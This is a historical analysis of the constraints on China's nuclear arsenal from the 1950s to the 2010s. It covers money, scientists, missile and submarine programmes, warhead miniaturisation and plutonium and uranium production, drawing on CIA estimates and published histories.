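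The CIA's analysts thought the money mattered less than the skilled people the program required. They cited a study that found a nuclear program like China's needs about 150 physicists, 325 chemists, 125 metallurgists and 1,200 engineers. They counted 147 physicists, 313 chemists and 90 metallurgists who had trained abroad and returned to China. The CIA considered this enough to lead the research, but concluded that weapons work of various kinds had probably absorbed a very large share of China's best scientists. Two of the country's largest steel mills had been crippled for five years, apparently because nobody could design and make the precision rolling equipment they needed.

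Scientists building bombs were not teaching. CIA analysts thought a crash program might even leave China with fewer highly trained researchers after a few years than a slower one would. So in 1964 China probably couldn't have run a second program of the same size, however much money its leaders were willing to spend.

### The dispute during the famine

China did all this during the Great Leap Forward, the rapid industrialization campaign that Mao began in 1958, and the famine it caused, in which at least 30 million people starved. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, in The Defence Horizon Journal, quotes official guidelines from July 1958 warning that other projects "will have to take second place" to nuclear weapons. Zhao writes that the nuclear program's scientists earned several times as much as other physicists and could get Maotai, a tightly rationed liquor.

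Even so, the famine affected the program. From late spring 1960 the nuclear areas were severely short of grain, as were Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. Teiwes and Sun, in their history of the retreat from the Great Leap, describe how Zhou Enlai asked Zeng Xisheng, who ran Anhui province, to send them some, though Anhui was itself starving. That summer the Soviet Union, which had provided equipment and nearly a thousand experts, called its experts home.

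Many officials wanted to stop developing nuclear weapons. Jiao and Sun (2025), in *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields*, describe a dispute at a meeting in the resort of Beidaihe in the summer of 1961. The departments that ran the defence industries wanted to put nuclear weapons aside and work on conventional ones, while the defence research departments argued that abandoning a research project halfway was the worst thing to do. Li Xuge, an officer who later commanded the Second Artillery, recalled that the economic officials had a reasonable case for waiting until the economy had recovered somewhat. Jiao and Sun, who work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, quote him even though they strongly approve of the decision to go on.

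The Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies 1958-1972* describes the split as one between Party factions. Mao's side valued the program for ideological reasons, while the side of Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, weighed its costs and benefits. This may be partly right, but departments defending their own budgets would explain much of the quarrel without ideology.

The Party leadership backed the bomb. On 16 July 1961 the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee ordered other parts of the government to transfer people and property to the nuclear ministry, in its *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure*. The ministry was to get 86 senior scientists and engineers, 14 factory and mine directors and Party secretaries, several instrument and equipment factories, two technical schools, about 50 doctors and medical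 researchers, a sanatorium and one good shaft-digging crew from the coal ministry.

The list is strangely short. The highest body of a party ruling well over 600 million people was allocating specialists by the dozen and arranging the transfer of a single mining crew. This is better evidence of how scarce skilled people were than Barnett's dollar figures.

Some argument continued after the directive. On 20 August Marshal Nie sent Mao a report recommending that China continue work on the bomb and the missiles, and Mao, Zhou and the foreign minister, Chen Yi, all supported it. Zhang Aiping toured the nuclear plants in October and reported in November that China might have a bomb in 1964 if it could secure the basic conditions for the work. The CIA's analysts could see that the advanced weapons program had been well protected during the worst months of the food crisis.

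The dispute had a public version in Hong Kong, where the newspaper publisher and novelist Louis Cha argued that China should put its economy before the bomb. Chen Yi thought China could do without trousers but not without the atomic bomb.

China's leaders paid for the bomb when they could least afford it, so they probably would not have let money stop them later from getting something they wanted as badly. But they may have been far less willing to pay for a two hundredth bomb than for the first, for which they let people go hungry. Their dispute was over whether to continue the program or wait, and neither side seems to have discussed how many bombs China should eventually have.

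### From 1965 to 1979: plenty of priority and a lot of damage

In September 1963 a Party conference approved an economic plan that put feeding and clothing people first, basic industry second, and defence and advanced weapons third. Within about a year Mao had changed course. China began building the Third Front, a second industrial base in the mountains of the interior, where enemy bombers would have more trouble reaching it. The nuclear program moved too, and the weapons designers left their base in Qinghai for northern Sichuan.

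The Third Front was a very expensive way to build factories, and it used money and engineers that could have gone into more weapons or food production. It was also a defence decision, since Mao was paying for industry that could survive a war rather than for a larger arsenal at the start of one.

The nuclear program had very high priority over other weapons. Zhao writes that it reportedly consumed more than half of the country's defence research and development budget between 1965 and 1979. That figure excludes the cost of producing and maintaining weapons, and we don't know how big the budget was. But it suggests a limit on how much more China could have spent on nuclear research by taking money from other weapons research, since a program that already receives over half the budget can't double its share.

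Production was likely to be a bigger problem than research. The CIA's analysts expected warheads to cost less than developing, deploying and maintaining even a crude missile or bomber force. They predicted China would have to concentrate on a very narrow range of delivery systems at any one time. On this view, the budget limited the number of missiles more than the number of warheads, although warheads would have been of little use without a way to deliver them.

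Then the Cultural Revolution hit the weapons complex. Zhao reports that between 1969 and 1971, about 80 percent of the managers at the nuclear research and manufacturing facilities and about 90 percent of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians were persecuted. The director of the base, Wu Jilin, was killed. Investigators detained the physicist Shijie Wei and many of his colleagues and accused them of forming secret sabotage and assassination groups. Wei later wrote an autobiographical novel about these years.

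The CIA had estimated a few years earlier that the nuclear program employed between 300 and 1,000 scientists and engineers, so there was nobody to replace the persecuted experts. "Persecuted" can mean anything from a humiliating meeting to death, so the percentages don't show how much work stopped. Some work continued, because both estimates have the arsenal growing to about 180 warheads by 1975. But the persecution must have caused the program to build less than it could have.

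The damage to the weapons program partly fits the constraint explanation, which includes weak institutions as well as lack of money. But Mao caused the damage himself, and leaving the scientists alone would have cost nothing, so it doesn't fit the idea of a poor country doing its best.

### Deng tells the military to wait

After Mao's death, Deng moved resources from the armed forces into economic development. Mao had argued for much the same shift in 1956 but did not keep to it.

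In 1985 Deng told the armed forces to be patient and announced a cut of a million troops. Even the DF-5 did not get enough money to make sure that it could reach the United States. Deng was holding back almost everything military, so the small nuclear budget of the 1980s was not simply a judgement about nuclear weapons.

The word "patient" also suggests that China would build more weapons once its economy had grown, which fits a lack of means better than chosen restraint.

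However, Deng continued the nuclear work. Liang (2026), in *September 2026 Books of Note*, summarizes Hui Zhang's history of the weapons program, which describes a campaign from the late 1970s to develop a second generation of warheads that would be smaller, more mobile, safer, more reliable and better at getting through defences. China kept testing until 1996. So Deng found money for better designs while, on the later estimate, the number of warheads was growing slowly.

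This is what one would expect from a leader who wanted a force that was "few but capable", but also from one who hoped to build a large force later, since it makes sense to design a warhead while waiting for the money to produce it in quantity. We therefore can't tell from what happened in the 1980s which of these Deng wanted.

### The money arrives and goes elsewhere

By the mid-1990s China could afford much more than it had bought under Deng. In 1995 and 1996 it tried to intimidate Taiwan, and the United States sent aircraft carriers. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing believed the bombing was deliberate. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham argues in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) that these crises made China's leaders painfully aware of how little leverage they had over the United States.

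According to Cunningham, China invested in precise conventional missiles, cyber operations and anti-satellite weapons, an approach she calls strategic substitution. It could instead have built more or different nuclear weapons and threatened to use them first in a war over Taiwan, or tried to build conventional forces good enough to win such a war outright. In *The Logic of Strategic Substitution*, a review of Cunningham's book, Kania (2025) writes that Chinese strategists thought the weapons China chose were more flexible than nuclear ones and that threats to use them were more credible. The strategists also expected China to develop these weapons faster than it could build a superior conventional force.

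Zhao, who also reviewed the book, adds the 2001 collision between a Chinese and an American military aircraft to the list of humiliations. He points out that only the Taiwan crisis exposed an actual gap in China's military abilities. In the other cases, China's leaders believed the United States was pushing their country around because it looked weak. They were spending to change that impression, and bigger nuclear forces would have been an obvious way to do it.

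By the later estimate, China's stockpile grew by one warhead between 1995 and 2005. The government could pay for several new kinds of advanced weapon, so it could surely have paid for another hundred warheads, and Brad Roberts noted that the Second Artillery was not short of funds. But China had stopped making bomb material by then, so money alone might not have been enough. Still, the number of warheads hardly changed when more money became available, which is what we would expect if China kept its arsenal small by choice.

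Cunningham's account supports a particular kind of restraint, though. It shows that China's leaders didn't think nuclear weapons would help with the problem that worried them most, because a threat to start a nuclear war over Taiwan would not have been credible. This is close to Mao and Deng's view that nuclear weapons are for deterring other nuclear weapons and not much else. The account doesn't show that China's leaders were satisfied with their nuclear force.

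Strategic substitution also reflected some constraint on China's means. Kania describes the new weapons as quick and feasible, and a country that could already match the American navy would have had less need for them. She also thinks strategic substitution and a nuclear buildup may compete for resources. If so, China's leaders were still working within a budget and gave warheads a fairly low priority.

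### Britain and France

Britain and France are useful comparisons because they also had small arsenals. Fravel and Medeiros estimate that China had about half as many warheads as either of them in 1985, and both had missile submarines at sea long before China did. The CIA's 1965 paper compares the three economies in general terms, and Barnett's essay includes output and population figures. Together they give a rough idea of the difference in wealth.

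| | China | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| National output, mid-1960s | About $43 billion | Larger than China's | Larger than China's |
| Population, mid-1960s | Over 700 million | Under one-fifteenth of China's | Under one-fifteenth of China's |
| Output per head, mid-1960s | About $60 | Over $900 | Over $900 |
| Share of output spent on the military | Near 10 percent | Somewhat lower | Somewhat lower |
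| Warheads, 1985 | 151, 222 or 425, depending on the estimate | About 350 | About 360 |

Income per head probably matters more than total income. A government can only spend what is left after people have eaten, and at $60 a head China had very little left. It was already devoting a larger share of its output to the military than Britain or France. It also had a much worse shortage of engineers and no alliance with the United States. So although Britain and France could afford about 350 warheads and a few submarines, this does not show that China could have afforded the same in 1965 or 1975.

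The comparison is weaker for 1985, because these incomes are twenty years older than the warhead counts. China's economy had grown a lot by then, though it was still by far the poorest of the three per person. The claim that China had half as many warheads also depends on which estimate is right. If the older series is right, China had more than either Britain or France, so there is no shortfall to attribute to poverty.

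Wealth alone doesn't produce a large arsenal. Britain and France were at least fifteen times as rich per head as China in the 1960s, yet they stopped at a few hundred warheads. Either could presumably have built more. They may have chosen not to because the United States helped protect them, but a government can clearly choose a total in the low hundreds. Missile submarines are better evidence of China's limits. They are expensive and very hard to build, but they would have made China's deterrent much safer, so anyone who believed in having a few survivable weapons should have wanted them badly.

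### When is a tight budget a choice?

Whether China could have afforded a larger arsenal has no clear answer unless we specify what its leaders would have had to give up. When a government says it can't afford something, it usually means that it would rather spend the money on something else. Deng could have bought more missiles in 1985 if he had been willing to build fewer power stations. The small number of missiles resulted from both a limited budget and the choice to put power stations first.

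China lacked the means to build a larger arsenal up to 1964. A larger program would have been extremely expensive, and China would have run out of physicists before it ran out of other spending to cut. Lack of means is also mostly the right explanation for 1965 to 1979, at least for an arsenal of many hundreds of weapons with the missiles to carry them, although Mao's policies made the limit much tighter than it had to be. China could probably have afforded somewhat more warheads in those years if he had spent less on the Third Front and let scientists stay in their laboratories.

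As far as money is concerned, China's small arsenal was a choice from the mid-1990s until 2019. China could have afforded more warheads without giving up anything its leaders could not spare, and for most of that time they bought other weapons.

The 1980s are the difficult case, because Deng was short of money and also gave the military low priority. When China's income later rose, it added very few warheads for about twenty years, which makes it less likely that lack of money alone had kept the arsenal small in the 1980s. This is not proof, because Jiang and Hu Jintao (leader from 2002 to 2012) made most of the spending decisions in those years, and Deng might have spent the money differently.

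## Could China have built more and better missiles and warheads?

A nuclear force takes engineers and tested designs as well as money, and China at first relied on the Soviet Union for the engineers and designs. In October 1957 Moscow reportedly promised China a sample atomic bomb. According to one account in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, Soviet officials had packed a bomb and its documents into sealed railway cars when their Party's leadership told them to take out the bomb and burn the documents. The Soviet Union ended its nuclear help in a letter of June 1959, and its last advisers left in 1960. Chinese engineers code-named their first bomb 596, after the year and month of the letter.

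Soviet help with missiles had gone much further before it stopped. *The Great Leap?* (Schiller 2024), a technical history of Chinese missiles, describes how the Soviet Union sent R-2 missiles in 1957 and supplied 10,151 volumes of drawings and documents. China flew its own copy of the R-2 in 1960. It had a range of only 590 km, but Chinese engineers in Moscow had learned a good deal about the longer-range R-12, and they based the DF-3 on it. Schiller suspects engineers on both sides may have kept cooperating for some years after 1960, because later Chinese missiles look so much like Soviet ones.

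All of this concerned liquid-fuel rockets. The Soviet Union gave China no help with solid fuel, which turned out to matter a lot.

### Four missiles in eight years

China's first DF-2 flight test, in March 1962, failed. Engineers had sketched an ICBM in 1961, but they abandoned it in 1963 because the economy was in ruins and they couldn't solve the technical problems. After the redesigned DF-2A flew successfully in 1965, the government approved a plan to develop four types of missile by 1972, each with a longer range than the last and reusing as much as possible from earlier ones.

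The dates and ranges below are mostly Schiller's. The numbers come from *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* and the Congressional Research Service's *China*, an August 2000 survey of Chinese missiles. The 1965 plan did not include the last three missiles.

| Missile | First flight | In service | Range | Fuel | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-2A | 1965 | 1966 | 1,250 km | Liquid | About 30 or about 90, depending on the source |
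| DF-3 | 1966 | 1971 | 2,800 km | Liquid | 40–45 launchers in the 1990s |
| DF-4 | 1970 | 1980 | About 4,750 km | Liquid | Between 12 and 25 around 2000 |
| DF-5 | 1971 | 1981 | 9,000 km or more | Liquid | 2 in 1984, about 18 in 1998 |
| JL-1 (submarine) | 1981 | Never a working deterrent | 1,700 km | Solid | 12 planned, for one submarine |
| DF-21 | 1985 | Between 1985 and 1991 | 1,700 km | Solid | Up to 50 launchers in 2000 |
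| DF-31 | 1990s | 2006 | 7,000 km or more | Solid | None before 2006 |

The first two missiles were roughly on schedule, and the other two were eight or nine years late. Mao had been even more optimistic when he guessed in June 1958 that ten years would be enough for atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and ICBMs. He was right about the bombs, but the ICBM took 23 years.

The DF-5 was late because it needed engines with 70 tonnes of thrust each, a new oxidiser, new alloys and engines that swivelled to steer the missile, none of which China had used on its earlier missiles. It also needed silos, which caused further problems.

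The DF-4 is harder to explain this way, because its first stage was a DF-3. The DF-4 flew successfully in January 1970, and in April a version with an extra stage put China's first satellite into orbit. Engineers then had to extend the missile's range by about 500 km after the 1969 clashes with the Soviet Union, and the Cultural Revolution slowed the work. But extending the range of a missile that already worked shouldn't have taken ten years.

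American intelligence noticed the slowdown. *Communist China's ICBM and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile Programs* (CIA, 1968) acknowledged that its explanations were speculative. One was bad management and poor coordination, caused partly by political turmoil.

In 1974 the CIA and other US intelligence agencies reached a different conclusion. Their top-secret estimate, *China's Strategic Attack Programs*, found that the general nature of the slowdown pointed to national policy decisions, "and not solely technical problems with individual programs". The analysts thought China was moving resources into agriculture and basic industry, and that its leaders felt safer because they could now retaliate against the Soviet Union and had better relations with the United States.

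The analysts' best evidence that China was holding back by choice was the slow progress of the DF-4 and the bomber, which could have strengthened the force quickly. China had hardly tested the DF-4 since 1971. Meanwhile, work continued, though slowly, on solid-fuelled missiles, a missile submarine and plants for bomb material. If engineering had been the only problem, the easier programs would probably have moved ahead of the harder ones. The pattern fits better with a government that didn't want many first-generation missiles and could wait for better ones. But the analysts were guessing at motives from satellite photographs and missile tests, and they also wrote in the estimate that China's economy of means reflected limited resources.

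### Why the missiles were slow to launch

A liquid-fuelled missile is heavy and dangerous to move once its tanks are full, so Chinese crews fuelled theirs only after rolling them out of their caves. The Congressional Research Service puts the preparation time at two to three hours for the DF-3A and about two and a half for the DF-4. The missile is in the open for much of that time, where a satellite can see it. Chinese leaders apparently set the limit on preparation time, two to three hours, by estimating how soon an enemy could strike a missile unit after spotting it from space.

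China's silo-based missiles were slow to launch at least partly by choice, not only because they used liquid fuel. The DF-3, DF-4 and DF-5 used storable propellants, which can stay in a missile's tanks for years, so in principle a DF-5 could have been kept in its silo ready to fire. China kept it unfuelled and stored the warhead elsewhere. American intelligence officials saw this mainly as a precaution against accidental or unauthorised launch.

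In a solid-fuelled missile, the fuel and oxidiser are already mixed in a block inside the motor, so the crew has no tanks to fill. The missile can travel on a truck and fire soon after it stops. The DF-15, a solid-fuelled short-range missile of the 1990s, needed about 30 minutes to prepare for launch.

Large solid-fuel motors are difficult to make. The block of propellant has to burn evenly, and once it is lit, it can't be shut off without a special mechanism. Chinese engineers had no Soviet drawings to copy and learned by building larger and larger motors. They started work on a motor 1 metre in diameter in 1966, then tested a 1.4-metre motor in 1978 and a 2-metre motor in 1983. The 2-metre motor led to the DF-31, China's first solid-fuelled ICBM. The missile entered service only in 2006, reportedly because China had trouble obtaining guidance systems.

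Lack of means is a strong explanation for why China had no mobile ICBM in 1975. It didn't have the motor, so it could not have built one however much its leaders wanted to. For about 25 years after the first DF-5s, China's only missiles able to reach the American mainland were in fixed silos.

### The submarine that stayed in port

The JL-1 was China's first solid-fuelled missile of its size, and it depended on three difficult projects at once: a new motor, a warhead that fit a payload of about 600 kg, compared with more than 2,000 kg on the DF-3, and a nuclear-powered submarine to carry the missile. The program began in March 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, and the missile first flew successfully in 1982.

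The JL-1 missile eventually worked, but the *Xia*, the submarine designed to carry 12 of them, did not. China launched the submarine in 1981. General Eugene Habiger, who had commanded US strategic nuclear forces, said it "went on one cruise" and had been essentially in dry dock ever since. US naval intelligence blamed a noisy and unreliable propulsion system. Noise is a serious fault because enemies find submarines by listening for them. Schiller cites a judgement that the JL-1 still wasn't fully operational in 2006, more than twenty years after it first flew.

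Even a quiet submarine would have been of limited use with this missile, which had a range of 1,700 km. The submarine would have had to sail far from home to threaten an American city, and it couldn't have hit Moscow from anywhere near China. Some Chinese officials also disliked the idea of putting so many of the country's few missiles on one submarine that an enemy could sink.

China slowed work on further submarines in the mid-1980s and then dropped them. This doesn't show that China preferred a small arsenal, because the *Xia*'s flaws were reason enough not to build another like it. China's leaders spent decades trying to get a submarine that could hide at sea, which makes it the clearest case of something China wanted and couldn't build.

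The effort did produce one useful weapon. In 1975 Zhang Aiping decided that the JL-1 should have a land-based version, which became the truck-mounted DF-21. China could move and hide this missile, but its range was as short as the JL-1's.

### The DF-5: unable to build more, or not asked to?

The DF-5 is a better test of whether China could have built more missiles, because China had a working missile by 1980. It flew its full range into the Pacific in May 1980, and the army had its first DF-5s less than a month later. China put them in experimental silos by December and finished two operational silos in mid-1981.

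China then added DF-5 missiles very slowly. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* counts 2 in 1984, 7 in 1994 and 18 by the end of the decade. Fravel and Medeiros use a figure of four for the early 1990s, but this may leave some out. Schiller reports that China had four of the improved DF-5A by 1992, and a few of the original DF-5s may still have been in service.

The early missiles, for which money was short under Deng, may not have been able to reach the United States, which was their main purpose. Schiller gives the original DF-5 a range of 9,000 km or more, and Los Angeles is over 10,000 km from central China. The DF-5A, which China developed between 1983 and the late 1980s, could fly at least 12,000 km. If 9,000 km is about right for the original, China had no dependable way to hit most large American cities until roughly 1990, about 25 years after its first nuclear test.

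Several things suggest that Chinese industry could have built more DF-5s if the government had ordered them:

- The same rocket, with modifications, launches satellites. It put satellites into orbit in 1975, 1976 and 1978, and by March 2024 its descendants in the Long March 2C and Long March 3 families had made well over 200 flights. Most of these came after the 1990s, so they say more about the later years than about 1985.
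- China reportedly built eight more DF-5s in 1998, before the factory at Wanyuan closed. At half that rate from 1986 on, it would have had about 50 by 1998. Eight may have been an unusual burst, perhaps to use up parts, but it is more than the whole force of 1994.
- American analysts measured the floor space of Chinese factories in satellite photographs and concluded that both the missile plants and the warhead plants were running below capacity. China seems to have built duplicate plants for both.

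The argument from factory floor space is the weakest of these, because a half-empty factory may be short of guidance systems or skilled welders, and a photograph would not reveal either shortage. Floor space also can't be used to estimate how fast China could dig and harden silos.

In the late 1980s China sold about 36 DF-3s to Saudi Arabia with conventional warheads. Schiller describes them as decommissioned missiles, so the sale is weak evidence about production, but a government that badly wanted more missiles would probably have kept them. When Beijing cut research funds in the mid-1980s, missile designers looked for foreign customers. Their DF-15 went from proposal to first flight in four years. By 2000 China had about 200 ballistic missiles facing Taiwan and was adding 50 a year, according to the American admiral commanding in the Pacific. Most were probably short-range missiles, which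 are much easier to build than a DF-5, but the industry could clearly produce missiles in quantity when it had a buyer.

So it seems likely that nobody asked for many more DF-5s, for at least two possible reasons. Zhang argues that leaders judged the force of the 1980s sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and then stopped building, which fits the restraint explanation. Hongxun Hua, who worked for the state missile company, gives an account closer to constraint in *China's Strategic Missile Programs* (1998). He writes that Deng ranked strategic missiles below conventional weapons and followed a principle of "acting according to one's ability".

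The DF-5's weaknesses were another reason not to build more of them. Engineers who worked on the silos reportedly called them "missile tombs", and American intelligence was almost certain that China's leaders thought the silos were vulnerable. In December 1984 the ministry in charge of missiles ordered a general move from liquid to solid fuel, and by 1986 it was planning a mobile missile, the DF-41, to replace the DF-5 by 2010. Buying fifty more DF-5s in the meantime would have meant spending a lot of money on missiles that China's leaders probably expected to lose early in a war.

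On this reading, China could have built more missiles but not the ones it wanted, and it chose to keep the number small partly because its technology was poor. But fifty silos would still have been much harder to destroy than seven, even with bad missiles in them. A government seriously worried about a surprise attack would probably have built more silos as a stopgap, so China's leaders evidently thought they could wait.

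### Smaller warheads

China's weapon designers didn't shy away from difficult work. For the first bomb they chose an implosion design, which squeezes the bomb material with explosives, although a simpler gun-type bomb was available. They then went straight for a two-stage hydrogen bomb when they could have settled for an easier design with a yield in the hundreds of kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand times that.)

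China's early warheads were powerful but very heavy. The weights in this table are approximate, and some include the shell that protects the warhead as it reenters the atmosphere.

| Missile | Weight | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| DF-2A, 1966 test | 1,290 kg | 12 kilotons |
| DF-3 and DF-4 | 2,000–2,200 kg | 3 megatons |
| DF-5 | Up to 3,200 kg | 4–5 megatons |
| JL-1 and DF-21 | 600 kg | 250–400 kilotons |
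| DF-31 | About 470 kg | Probably hundreds of kilotons |

A heavy warhead needs a big missile, and a big missile is hard to put on a truck or in a submarine. So even when China had enough warheads, their size limited the kind of force it could have.

Progress was slow in the 1970s. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that China had proved only one new warhead design, for the DF-5, in 21 tests between 1972 and 1984. But the weapons program could move quickly when necessary. Zhang writes that after the border clashes of 1969, it rushed the DF-3's warhead into production before the proof test.

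The most detailed account of what came next is Zhang's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025). Zhang uses books and online recollections that former weapons scientists have published since the 1990s to try to work out the purpose of every test. He finds that the second generation of warheads was smaller and lighter than most foreign analysts had thought. According to Liang's review of the book, by the last test in July 1996 China had warheads roughly comparable to American ones in yield and size. In a conference paper, *Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications* (2025), Zhang also argues that more of China's missiles could carry multiple warheads than people had believed.

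Some evidence from outside China fits this. In May 1992 China set off its largest underground explosion, which one group of analysts put at about 660 kilotons. According to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update 1999* (1999), the device was reportedly a warhead for the DF-31 or DF-41. If it was the 470 kg warhead in the table, it weighed about a quarter as much as the DF-3's warhead and gave almost the same yield per kilogram. That would be impressive, because small warheads usually yield less per kilogram. None of the tests in 1995 and 1996 exceeded about 150 kilotons. China was then hurrying to finish its new designs before a test ban.

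Some caution about Zhang's sources makes sense, because retired weapons scientists have an interest in making their work look good. How much China owed to its own designers is also in dispute. A 1999 US intelligence assessment found that China had obtained basic design information on several modern American warheads by spying, and that this had probably sped up its program. But the source of the ideas hardly matters to the question of what China could build.

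By 1996, China had warhead designs ready for a more modern force, and the current buildup uses them. China had no suitable ICBM for them until the DF-31 arrived ten years later. The DF-5 could have carried several of the lighter warheads, and American intelligence thought in 1999 that China already had the technical ability to arm it this way, but China waited until 2015 to do so.

### Did technology come before strategy?

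John Lewis and Hua Di made the best-known argument that technology shaped the force in *China's ballistic missile programs* (1992). They argued that the missile program followed what engineers were able to build, and that strategy had little to do with it. In their account, leaders set broad goals, engineers moved from shorter to longer ranges, and ideas about how to use the missiles came later.

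Lewis and Xue (2012), in *Making China's nuclear war plan*, date China's first nuclear strategy to the mid-1980s, after all four missiles of the 1965 plan had entered service. China therefore can't have derived the design of the DF-5, one of the four, from a nuclear strategy.

But China did have a strategy in the sense of a general idea of what the weapons were for, rather than a detailed war plan. Guidelines from 1958, probably issued by the Central Military Commission, called for high-yield warheads and long-range missiles. Zhou Enlai repeated this in 1964, and the weapon designers took it as a reason to choose the harder type of hydrogen bomb. Political aims changed the missiles too. China extended the DF-4's range so that it could reach Moscow, a detail that Schiller takes from Lewis and Hua's own article.

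In a paper for the National Intelligence Council's conference volume *China and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), Bates Gill and James Mulvenon argue that technology limited China's options, and that its leaders made rational choices within those limits and "made a virtue out of necessity". For example, China aimed at cities because its missiles weren't accurate enough to hit much else.

This seems right about the types of weapon, and Lewis and Hua are persuasive about the order in which the missiles appeared, but they explain much less about how many China built. Engineers with working designs and idle factories usually want orders, but someone above them was keeping the orders small. If the engineers had been in charge, one might even expect a larger arsenal.

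### What American analysts expected

American intelligence agencies regularly forecast what China would build, and we can now compare some of these forecasts with what it built. For warheads, the last column gives both the older and the newer estimate introduced above.

| Year of forecast | What analysts expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | About 6 ICBMs and one or two missile submarines by 1980, or 30 and 4 if China hurried | A first few DF-5s in experimental silos in December 1980, and no missile submarine |
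| 1984 | 16 ICBMs by 1994 | 7 |
| 1984 | 818 warheads by 1994 | About 400, or about 234 |
| 1984 | A solid-fuelled ICBM by 1994 | 2006 |
| 1994 | 24–28 ICBMs by 2000 | 18–20 |
| 1996 | The DF-31 in service around 2000 | 2006 |

All of these forecasts were too high or too early. Nukestrat's *DIA Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Forces* says the 1984 forecast for 1994 was 100 percent too high, assuming China had about 400 warheads. Based on the later estimate, it was 250 percent too high. Some assessments of China's existing forces were also wrong. The Nautilus Institute's *1974 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000) quotes the US Pacific Command as saying that a limited-range ICBM, apparently the DF-4, was in service in 1974, six years before China declared it operational.

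A missed forecast is evidence of restraint only if the analysts were right about what China could build. China wanted a solid-fuelled ICBM, for example, but got it later than forecast, mostly because the missile was hard to build.

The ICBM forecasts are more informative because the DF-5 already existed by 1984. The analysts expected China to keep building a proven missile at a moderate pace, but it built fewer than half as many as they expected. They had assumed that China would use its factories much as the superpowers did. The Pentagon was more careful in 1997, writing that China would probably have the industrial capacity to build as many as a thousand new missiles in ten years, "though not necessarily the intent". Most of those would have been shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads.

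In a footnote to the 1974 estimate, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency asked for a third, lower forecast, in which China would give up ICBMs to spend more on other things. China did something fairly close to this over the next fifteen years.

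## Did China have enough plutonium and uranium for more bombs?

American analysts believed that China's warhead plants were running below capacity. This could have been due to a lack of orders or a lack of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. China seems to have stopped making both for weapons in the late 1980s, though it has never officially announced this or published the size of its stock. The most detailed estimates, by Hui Zhang, suggest that China could have had about 700 warheads without making more material, compared with the roughly 290 it had in 2019.

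### From uranium to bomb material

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. To make weapon-grade uranium, China raised the share of uranium-235 to about 90 percent. Its early plants did this by gaseous diffusion, turning uranium into a gas and pumping it against a porous membrane. The molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through a little more often. Each pass raises their share by a tiny amount, so a plant has to repeat the step many times, which takes an enormous amount of electricity. Engineers measure the work of separation in separative work units (SWU), and a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes a bit over 190 SWU.

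Plutonium is made in reactors, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 within days. If the fuel stays in too long, plutonium-240 also builds up, which can set a bomb off too early and weaken the explosion. Operators therefore remove the fuel before much plutonium-240 forms. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. A reactor like China's makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. At 600 megawatts, running 80 percent of the time, it would make about 158 kg a year.

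A modern hydrogen bomb usually needs both plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU). The plutonium goes into the first stage, a small fission bomb that sets off the second stage, which contains HEU. Whichever material runs out first therefore limits how many warheads a country can build. Engineers can reuse the material from old warheads in new ones, so a country's supply is everything it has ever made, minus what it has lost, exploded or given away.

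### Two enrichment plants and two reactors

Zhang (2017) pieced together the production history in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* from official Chinese books and former workers' recollections. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* page gives different shutdown dates for the reactors, so the table shows both. The uranium outputs are rough conversions from Zhang's plant capacity figures.

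| Site | Material | Started | Stopped producing for weapons | Highest yearly output for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou enrichment plant | HEU | January 1964 | About 1980 | About 0.9 tonnes |
| Heping enrichment plant | HEU | June 1970 | 1987 | About 0.8 tonnes |
| Jiuquan reactor | Plutonium | October 1966 | 1984 or 1986 | 190 kg |
| Guangyuan reactor | Plutonium | December 1973 | 1984 or by 1989 | 205 kg |

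China almost did without uranium enrichment. The delegation that went to Moscow in 1956 to ask for nuclear help didn't request an enrichment plant at first, because it thought one would cost too much and use too much power. Its members then realised that China needed one, and recalled reading that a small American plant had cost about $500 million, which seemed affordable. The Soviet side was surprised by the request, but offered some second-hand equipment two days later.

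When the Soviet experts left in August 1960, the main building at Lanzhou was standing, but the Jiuquan reactor was little more than a concrete slab. China suspended work on the reactor and concentrated on Lanzhou, which is why its first bomb used uranium. The uranium bomb surprised analysts in Washington, who had assumed the Lanzhou building was too small to make weapon-grade material.

Bomb material probably limited China's arsenal in the early 1970s. In January 1969 some of the Jiuquan reactor's fuel melted, along with the aluminium channel that held it, and workers needed more than 20 hours in high radiation to deal with it. Later the water tank supporting the reactor core began to leak, and the reactor reached full power only in mid-1975. On Zhang's assumptions about its power, it had made about 0.7 tonnes of plutonium by the end of that year, enough for roughly 170 warheads at 4 kg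 each. The Guangyuan complex didn't start separating plutonium until 1976. China had about 180 warheads at the time, but some of the early ones used only uranium, so the comparison isn't exact.

Plutonium stopped being the limit soon afterwards. In 1976 the nuclear ministry ordered an increase in the two reactors' combined output to that of two and a half reactors of the original design, and they reached that level by the end of the decade. Between 1976 and 1979 they made about 1.4 tonnes of plutonium, enough for some 350 warheads at 4 kg each. The arsenal grew much more slowly, by about 40 warheads from 1975 to 1985 on the later estimate and by 240 on the older one.

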